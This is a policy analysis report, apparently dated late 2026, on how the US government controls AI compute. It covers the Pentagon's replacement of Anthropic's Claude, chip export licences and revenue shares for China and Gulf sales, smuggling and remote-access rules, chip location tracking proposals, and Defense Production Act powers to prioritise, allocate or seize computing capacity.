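When Hegseth announced the ban, Claude was already part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model". That dependence explains why the ban treated Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from but required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

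The threat was never tested, because Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. Although the military relied on Claude, Anthropic had limited leverage over current operations because the Pentagon and its contractors already had working copies that the company could not switch off. Anthropic could have withheld its engineers' help and its future models, but threatening to withhold either during a war would have supported the claim that it was unreliable.

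Replacing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but on 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven. *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact.

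Sankar's company supplies Maven, so he has an interest in saying that the change went smoothly. Michael, who led the fight with Anthropic, likewise told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. There is little independent evidence either way. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes with Claude at home. But he mainly blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build AI agents, and a different model would not have added them.

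A government can therefore push a supplier quite hard over a model the government already has, especially if it can wait several months for a replacement. It has much less power to make the supplier produce something new. If the Pentagon had wanted a version of Claude retrained to control weapons, it would have needed Anthropic's staff to build it. Of Hegseth's threats, only the one to use the Defense Production Act might have legally forced them to, and no court has ruled on whether the Act allows that.

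A developer has more power over a customer when it runs the model on chips that it owns or rents, because it can cut off access the same day. The Pentagon largely avoided that risk with Claude Gov by keeping copies on systems that Anthropic could not reach. The Pentagon would still depend on a developer for each new model, and Michael said that the leading model changes every month, or even every week. His remedy was to buy from several developers at once.

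## How do export licences let governments decide where compute goes?

Nvidia cannot lawfully ship its H200 chip to Shanghai or Abu Dhabi without an export licence from the US government, which owns no shares in the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, can refuse the licence or attach conditions about who uses the chips and where. No federal stake described so far gives the government that much control over who a chip maker sells to. But a licence works best before delivery, because BIS has few ways to take back a chip that is already running in another country.

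### From application to delivery

An exporter first has to work out whether its chip needs a licence. BIS scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000. The controls cover most data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and some denser chips that score less.

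The exporter, usually a chip maker, a server maker or a cloud company fitting out its own site abroad, then applies for a licence. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and the outcome depends heavily on which standard they use. They will almost certainly refuse the application under a presumption of denial, whereas case-by-case review requires them to weigh the buyer and its plans.

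In January 2026 BIS moved Chinese purchases of the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude the B200. The applicant must show or promise that:

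- China and Macau will get no more than half as much computing power from that chip model as American customers have received;
- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out military users and other banned parties;
- BIS will receive a list of any cloud customers from China and seven other places;
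- those who rent the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

The limit of one half is looser than it sounds because it counts American sales from the chip's launch onwards. If American customers had bought 600,000 H200s, an exporter could send 300,000 to China. The condition on trained models is more ambitious than anything in the US Steel charter or the Intel agreement, since it covers the chips' output as well as the chips. It is also very hard to check. BIS promises to confirm the exporters' statements routinely, but its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

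### The rules in December 2026

A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises its main changes, which do not include the January policy on the H200. Together the two rules produce this position:

| Where the chips would go | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China or Macau, H200-class chips or weaker | Case-by-case review, with the conditions above |
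| China or Macau, stronger chips | Presumption of denial |
| A company with a Chinese parent, in any other country | Presumption of denial |
| A data centre abroad that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies | Licence required, whatever the country |
| The UAE and Saudi Arabia | Licence required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence required, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |

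The United States began controlling advanced AI chips in October 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up tiered licensing worldwide. The rule also put controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't formally remove it for another 18 months. Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge the risk themselves in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule.

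When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally issued the replacement rule, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). This unusual credit may mean the White House no longer trusted BIS to handle the matter alone. The rule was the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

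Governments would find it difficult to make such quick reversals through a shareholding, because the other party would normally have to agree. Most of the promises about US Steel's plants run until 2035, while Nvidia has no comparable assurance about what it may sell in China next year.

### A share of the revenue from China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier export limits. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

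Lawyers quickly raised two objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court relied on that ban to strike down a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo. Congress has also barred fees for processing export licence applications. The White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal side. Officials presented the 15% as voluntary, but that argument is weak, since neither company would have paid if it could have had the licences for free. Still, the companies wanted the sales, so like Intel's board they had little reason to sue.

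The H200 arrangement, which Trump announced in December 2025 at a rate of 25%, seems designed to avoid the legal problem with export taxes. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia could have shipped them to China from there. But the January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, where the laboratory tests must take place. The chips therefore enter the country first, and the government collects the 25% as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Import tariffs have a much firmer legal basis than export taxes, but a court might still treat this one as an export tax because the chips come to America only to be sent abroad again.

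The government's 15% share of H20 and MI308 sales would have been small. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, which would have produced about $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, which would have produced about $58.5 million. It is unclear how much of this the government collected, since Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that no regulation yet required the payment. The H200 brought in more. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). If customs charged 25% on the full price, the government received about $600 million.

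### Beijing's answer

A government can block a chip sale by refusing an export licence, but granting one doesn't guarantee the sale. In July 2026, six months after the H200 rule, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was holding the chips back. It wanted companies to use Chinese chips, and in 2025 it had already told them to stop buying a weaker Nvidia chip.

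ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

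Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China, and Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace". The US had been offering permission for ten months, during which first Beijing and then Nvidia held back the sales.

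### Does the money tempt Washington to say yes?

The revenue shares seem unlikely to sway licensing decisions for budgetary reasons, though critics worry that a government which earns money from each sale will approve sales it ought to refuse. Even if Nvidia had kept selling $2.4 billion a quarter, the tariff would have raised about $2.4 billion a year, or roughly 0.03% of federal spending. The timing of the H20 approval doesn't fit that worry very well either, because the administration agreed to allow those sales a month before it settled on the 15% share.

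The H200 is a harder case because Trump announced the approval and the 25% together, though he may have cared more about appearing to win a good price than about the amount. The November rule also restricted Chinese companies' rented access to American chips, on which Washington collects no tariff, but not the sales that it does tax. This could suggest that revenue influenced the rule, but it may also be because licensed sales already came with conditions and most rentals had none.

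The payments are defensible if the government has already decided, for other reasons, that a sale is safe. Taxpayers get some of the revenue, and the higher price probably reduces how much China buys. But the payments don't justify selling a chip that would be dangerous in Chinese hands, because giving the government 25% of the price doesn't reduce the danger.

The greater harm is probably to US credibility. The Netherlands restricts exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, largely because the US urged it to. Dutch ministers could fairly ask why a Dutch company should give up sales to China when an American one can pay a tariff and sell there.

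### Chips for the Gulf

In the Gulf, the US government has used licences to get investment as well as security promises. Under a framework that Trump and the UAE announced in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, Reuters reported. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

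The first approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of what G42 might have expected in a year under the framework, and less than a tenth of the number Oracle agreed to buy for Abilene. Approving small batches helps the government issuing the licences, because buyers who want more chips have a reason to follow the rules on the ones they already have.

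The investment promise does less for security. A UAE-funded data centre in Ohio doesn't make it harder to misuse a chip in Abu Dhabi, though it might make the UAE more reluctant to quarrel with the US. The objection to revenue shares applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because the promised investments are far larger than any tariff on the H200.

### Microsoft's seat on G42's board

Gulf funds' stakes in American developers came without any disclosed board seats. By contrast, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 for a minority stake in April 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in what Microsoft called a binding agreement. G42 had been under American pressure over its Chinese ties and was removing Huawei equipment.

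Smith's board seat is probably the least important part of the arrangement, because one director can learn a good deal about G42's plans but can't outvote the rest. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. That right is closer to the Pentagon's covenants at MP Materials than to ordinary shareholder power. The US government holds no shares in G42 and depends on Microsoft to press a claim, which Microsoft might be slow to do against its own business partner.

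The US government's direct control over compute abroad comes from licensing chip exports. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences to ship chips to the UAE with computing power equal to 81,900 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. About a quarter of that was licensed under the Biden administration and the rest in September 2025. Microsoft runs the chips in its own data centres. This should make the licence conditions easier to enforce than if a foreign company ran them, because Microsoft has far more to lose in the United States.

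### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers can get around licensing rules by lying about the buyer. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has reliable data on where chips go after delivery.

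In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers to China, according to a summary of NBC's reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. House Democrats are asking for records on a separate investigation, into Megaspeed of Singapore, and on whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Only the Commerce Department is responsible for investigating breaches of the export rules, according to GAO, so any mistakes it makes leave a large gap in enforcement.

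Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could usually rent export-controlled chips in a third country instead of smuggling them. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November rule closes part of this gap by applying controls to the data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. This threshold is low, equal to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, whereas a frontier cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips. Sites count as one data centre only if they share work over a network, so a Chinese customer could presumably stay under the threshold by renting 700 H200s at each of several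 separate sites, although it would struggle to train a leading model that way.

BIS can also influence how chips are used after it has allowed their export. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS can enforce this without seizing any chips, because a data-centre company that can't buy Nvidia's next chips will soon lose its customers. The threat is weaker for a company that doesn't plan to expand. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster also think some of BIS's claims about the legality of older arrangements could be challenged.

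### Could the chips report where they are?

Congress is considering a more direct answer to smuggling, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options.

A location signal shows how far a chip can be from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler in Shenzhen could only delay the reply, which would make the chip appear farther from Singapore.

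The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that of course the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but his report of the company's view of its own chips is stronger evidence than a trade association's general doubts.

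The Chip Security Act may require less than the technology allows. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose "periodic" audits over location signals. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, points out that a smuggler with notice of an audit can move the evidence first. That is a fair reading of the text, but Commerce could fix the problem by choosing surprise inspections.

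Commerce might also have a financial interest in one of the suppliers. In June, Multibeam and two other firms wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill, acknowledging that they develop location technology and would benefit. A month later, Commerce signed a letter of intent to take a stake in a chip company called Multibeam, which appears to be the same firm.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of measures to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even a perfect location check would show only that a chip was still in Malaysia, not who was renting it.

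### A licence or a share?

| What the government wants | Export licence | Shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse a particular foreign buyer | Yes | Only with a consent right that covers customers |
| To control a company it has not invested in | Yes | No |
| To see who uses the chips | If the licence requires reports | If the contract includes information rights |
| To influence chips after delivery | Through licence conditions and the threat to future supplies | Only if the company still operates them |
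| To control clusters inside the United States | No | Yes, with suitable consent rights |
| To get computing time for itself | No | Only with an allocation clause |

A licence is the better tool for keeping chips away from a foreign buyer because it costs the government almost nothing and covers the whole industry at once. But it leaves companies with little protection against a bad decision, because Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and from most of the court review that comes with it. An American company that loses a licence has far less recourse than companies had under Belgium's golden shares, and it would be unwise to use that recourse if it wants many more licences.

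BIS would probably have no say if Tarn Compute rented one of its three clusters to a foreign developer, even a Chinese one. The clusters are all in the United States, so the lease would send no chip abroad, and the November rule applies only to exports and to changes of use in other countries. The defence department could still use its golden share to block the lease if it were large enough to need consent.

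## Which emergency powers could redirect compute?

If the defence department wanted to use Tarn Compute's largest cluster itself, and not just block its lease to a foreign developer, it could place an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Tarn would have to fill that order before it served the developer. The department would not need to own shares in Tarn, but it would have to pay for the computing time. It might need to act soon, because most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

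### How a rated order works

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them ahead of all others. The Commerce Department runs this priority system for industrial goods and services. The agency placing the order, usually the Pentagon, includes a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defence use.

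The rating is either DO or DX. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules, a DO order takes priority over ordinary orders, and a DX order takes priority over both DO and ordinary orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of its most urgent programmes.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and it must give written reasons if it refuses. Two or three weeks would be too slow during a major cyberattack, but agencies can set shorter deadlines for emergency orders. A parallel rule for the disaster agency FEMA, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows as little as six hours. Commerce changed parts of its own rules in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2026), so some of these details may have changed.

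A rated order doesn't always hurt other customers. Russell (2025) explains in *Defense Production Act*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that such an order takes preference only if the company can't meet all its delivery dates. If Tarn had a suitable idle cluster, it could give that cluster to the department without taking compute from the foreign developer.

The rating also passes down the supply chain. If Tarn needed 5,000 more chips to fill a DO order, it would have to put the same rating on its order to a server maker, which would put it on its order to Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) requires each company to repeat all four elements, but lets companies leave the rating off purchases below $125,000.

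A company that wilfully breaks the rules of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison for those responsible, or both. The fine would be negligible for a cloud company, but the government can also seek an injunction, which could make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled its priority-rated orders, according to the *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) by SkyWater Technology, an American chip manufacturer.

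### When can a company refuse?

A company must turn down a delivery date it cannot meet, but it then has to offer the earliest date it can. It must also protect rated orders it has already accepted, unless the new order has a higher rating. Beyond that, it may refuse if:

- the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it doesn't supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years.

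A frontier developer that has only ever trained its own models on its own cluster could argue that the exception for a company's own use applies because it has no computing time for sale. A company loses that protection once it starts selling. Under an older text of the rule published by FEMA, it must then accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. SpaceX has rented Colossus capacity to Anthropic, so it would probably have to accept a rated order for at least as much.

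Oddly, this makes the companies that share their compute the easiest for the government to reach. Companies that don't share it still aren't fully protected. Commerce can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse, and an agency could order AI services from a developer that sells them but doesn't rent out its chips.

### Who pays for the disruption?

The Act gives an agency's orders priority, but the government still has to pay for them, and the Act doesn't increase the agency's budget. The supplier can't charge more than it does for comparable ordinary orders. At the Lambda price used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $540 million for three months.

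Customers further back in the queue may get nothing. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon ran short of Tepezza, a treatment for an eye disease, because its contract manufacturer had to give production slots to Covid-19 vaccines. A start-up that lost its cluster halfway through a training run would be in a similar position.

Under Section 707 of the Act, a supplier isn't liable for damages that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering dozens of jets late during the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned Eastern's award of about $24.5 million and held that the Act could excuse delays caused by informal government requests as well as by formal ratings.

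That ruling makes informal pressure more effective. A cloud company that moved the Pentagon up its queue after a phone call could plausibly claim the same defence, although a written order would be much safer. A foreign customer might also sue in its own country, where a judge would not have to apply section 707.

### Allocating a scarce good

While a priority order helps one buyer, an allocation order lets the government control how a whole market distributes something. The Commerce rules let it require companies to set capacity aside for future rated orders, cap the amount available for a given use, or divert facilities from one purpose to another. For compute, this would be the broadest power in the Act. An order could reserve a tenth of every large cloud provider's capacity for defending hospitals and power grids, or move clusters from training new models to running existing ones.

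The president must make two findings before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government can't meet defence needs in another way without seriously disrupting the market and causing hardship. A shortage of AI chips might support the first finding, but the second would be harder to defend if the Pentagon could outbid other customers.

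The government has seldom used its power to allocate materials. Russell counts one allocation order between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, which controlled scarce medical supplies, especially protective equipment, from April 2020 to June 2021. President Trump used the power again in 2026, after finding on 30 July that certain recoverable minerals were scarce. A Commerce order took effect on 27 August and runs for a year, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It covers tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium batteries. Pillsbury explains that sellers must make all of their monthly sales to US persons unless Commerce grants an exception.

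Baker McKenzie points out that the scrap order rests on the Defense Production Act (DPA), not on ordinary export controls. The government could use the same approach for clusters inside the United States, which export licences don't cover, by ordering American cloud providers to serve domestic customers first. The scrap order took effect four weeks after the finding, which is fast for a regulation but would be slow in a crisis.

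It is less clear whether computing time counts as a "material". The Act's definition includes services ancillary to using a product, and renting out a chip arguably fits. If it doesn't, the government could argue that it needs no scarcity finding, since that requirement mentions only materials. A court would probably be wary of a reading that gave the president more freedom over cloud computing than over physical materials.

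### Does the Act reach clouds, chips and models?

Chips are the easy case because they are plainly materials. A rated order could move the Pentagon ahead of Microsoft or Oracle for the next delivery from Nvidia. But TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, where an American rating has no legal force. The United States has arrangements with some foreign governments to help each other with urgent defence orders, and the 2024 rule added nine countries to its list, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan. A DX rating could therefore change who gets Nvidia's chips without increasing the supply.

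It is less clear whether the Act applies to cloud services, but the government has the better argument. The Act covers services and facilities as well as materials. It defines services to include work needed to develop or use critical technology, and facilities to include services relating to the use of a building. A cloud company could reply that Congress had factories in mind, where a priority order delays a delivery, whereas a rated order for a full cluster would take away capacity that another customer is already using. The company would be right about the harm, but the Act gives defence work priority over "performance" under any other contract, which includes keeping a cluster running for a tenant.

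At Abilene, an order for computing time would have to go to Oracle, and an order for access to OpenAI's models would have to go to OpenAI.

Forcing a developer to change a model is much harder to justify. Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic raised this question without settling it. The answer probably depends on what the order asks for:

| Order | Best argument for the government | Best argument for the developer |
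|---|---|---|
| More of a model it already sells to agencies | This is an ordinary priority order | Little, if it has the capacity |
| The same model without limits on its use | The limits aren't regular terms of sale, since the developer varies them by customer | A usage policy is a term of sale, and a buyer who rejects it can be refused |
| A retrained model | The Act covers any company "capable" of the work, and Commerce can override the usual grounds for refusal | It doesn't supply that product, and the Act governs the order of work, not its content |

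The government's best precedent for ordering a company to make a new product is from the pandemic. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against General Motors, which didn't normally make ventilators, and in April the company received a $489 million rated contract for 30,000 of them. But GM was already working with a ventilator maker and was willing to build them, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a company objected.

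A developer could add that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant a 1950 law to let presidents redesign commercial software. It might also argue that choosing how a model answers is a form of speech. These arguments seem strong enough that a court would probably reject an order to retrain a model, though it might order delivery of a less restricted version that already existed. Even if the government won, it couldn't stop the engineers from resigning, because Section 101 excludes employment contracts.

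### What past orders show

Federal agencies routinely place rated orders. Russell reports that they placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day, almost all for military goods and services such as aircraft and ship parts. The total is approximate because the Pentagon estimated its share from the number of main contracts it awarded.

Civilian emergencies account for a tiny share of all ratings. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500, nearly half of them for supplies after natural disasters. An agency that suddenly needed a computing cluster would therefore be applying an established system to a market it doesn't know well.

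GAO found that the rating system had trouble even in familiar markets. Pentagon and health department offices, and the companies they ordered from, didn't always understand that they had to pass ratings on to suppliers. During the pandemic, agencies also struggled to keep track of their rated contracts. In computing, if a cloud company received a rating but forgot to put it on its order for networking equipment, the chips might arrive on time but sit unused until that equipment came.

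The Act also lets companies sign voluntary agreements that give them limited protection from antitrust law while they work together in an emergency. Cloud companies could use one to pool spare capacity, which they might prefer to competing DX orders. But they would need to sign it before the emergency. FEMA created an agreement for medical supplies in 2020, but Russell found that the agency struggled to do so in time to have a meaningful effect, partly because of required waiting periods.

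### The 2023 order on large training runs

The closest the government has come to using the DPA on frontier AI was in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to give the Commerce Department information about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This included who owned the model's weights, how developers protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H200 chips by the measure used in the export rules.

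The reporting requirement in Biden's order gave the government some of the information that a board observer gets, from every large developer at once and without an investment, but no power to stop a training run. Biden's officials began collecting reports, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making them quarterly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the rule was final.

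The order's legal basis was section 705, which lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. The best argument for the order is that the government can't plan to use industrial capacity it doesn't know about. Critics objected that Biden was using a wartime supply law to regulate AI safety. The objection is stronger for reporting safety tests than for reporting clusters, since an official who might place a rated order needs to know where the chips are.

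Trump's revocation left section 705 intact, so he or a later president could ask companies for this information again. His administration has continued to use the Act to collect data in other industries. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) sought comments on a plan to collect information about copper from companies under the priorities rules. An updated list of clusters would be the easiest way to prepare for using any of the powers described here, but the government currently has no general requirement that produces one.

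### Is the Act still in force?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) was still in force in early December 2026, but it was close to expiring. Congress normally renews it for a few years at a time, and most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September. On 1 September the House passed a stopgap spending law by 370 votes to 48, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law's text, published by GovInfo, moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December.

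That extension is why Trump could use the Act on 22 October, during a fuel shortage linked to the war with Iran. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reported that he made oil projects eligible for financial incentives. These incentives fall under Title III of the Act, which allows loans, purchases and subsidies, and they don't give any order priority. Trump had made similar energy determinations in April, including one for natural gas pipelines, processing and storage. The April determinations also waived the usual limits, under which spending more than $50 million on a shortage requires an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III money can help data centres by increasing the supply of power, but it gives the government no claim on their chips.

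In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The record supports this claim for Title III, which presidents have used for projects ranging from vaccines to clean energy, but less so for priority ratings, which are still overwhelmingly military.

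Congress had not passed another extension of the DPA by 3 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Senate majority leader John Thune had taken a first procedural step towards combining a new stopgap with the annual defence bill. Either bill would be a natural place for an extension, since a defence bill extended the DPA in December 2025 and a stopgap extended it in September.

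A short lapse in the Act would be awkward but probably not disastrous. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush relied on other laws to keep priority orders going, including the Selective Service Act, which covers goods for the armed forces. That fallback would work for military chips, but less well for cloud services and hardly at all for a civilian emergency. Section 707's protection from lawsuits doesn't expire with the rest of the Act.

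### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 to approve a longer renewal, H.R. 7688. The Congressional Research Service had found no matching Senate bill as of August. The table combines the Service's summary of H.R. 7688 with the bill's text as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

| Subject | Law in early December 2026 | H.R. 7688 |
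|---|---|---|
| When the president can use Title I | When he considers it necessary for national defence | Only to address a declared national emergency or natural disaster, or a public health emergency |
| Controlling a civilian market | No fixed time limit | One year, plus up to 180 days |
| Buying shares | Not mentioned | Only below 15% of a company, and only if it can't raise private equity on reasonable terms |
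| Top fine for withholding information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The new trigger may not be a serious restraint. A president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and dozens are already in effect, some decades old. If courts let him rely on existing emergencies, an order for computing time would need little more than a sentence linking it to one of them. He would still have to name the emergency in public, which current law doesn't require.

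The limit on shares would have more effect. The Pentagon's 15% stake in MP Materials would slightly exceed it. The bill would also require the government to sell such shares as soon as commercially feasible. It would therefore discourage using DPA money to build a lasting position in a chip or data-centre company, but it would not affect Commerce's stakes under the CHIPS Act.

The bill would also create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, possibly including AI and semiconductors, affect national defence. In June a member filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) to add similar Title I limits to the House defence bill. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would simply extend the existing Act to 2031. With the deadline so close, another short extension seems more likely than the full reform.

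### Could a president seize a data centre?

A rated order leaves the company in control of its machines. A president who wanted the government to run them would need a different legal power. In the steel seizure case, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman's takeover of the steel mills was unlawful because he had no such power.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the war effort depended on steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because no law had authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

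When Truman seized the steel mills, the Defense Production Act (DPA) contained a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it hadn't followed the required steps, which it said were too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. A president who seized a cluster under the DPA today would be in a worse position than Truman, because he would be claiming a power that Congress had deliberately let lapse.

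The Selective Service Act grants a narrower power. If a company refuses a proper order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, the president can take over the plant and pay compensation. This could apply to a chip factory, but it is a poor fit for a data centre, which rents out computing time and doesn't produce articles.

Congress has authorised ordinary rated orders, so *Youngstown* doesn't make them unlawful. But it's uncertain whether the DPA covers retraining a model, and if a court decided that it doesn't, the president couldn't use the emergency alone as authority to order it.

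### Chips in Europe, property in Britain

The European Union has a version of the rated order, but only for chips. Under the 2023 Chips Act, member states' governments can declare a semiconductor crisis for up to 12 months through the Council, on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then require certain chip factories to prioritize orders for critical sectors at a fair price, and the Act protects those factories from breach-of-contract claims. The power covers factories with special status under the Act and other companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money.

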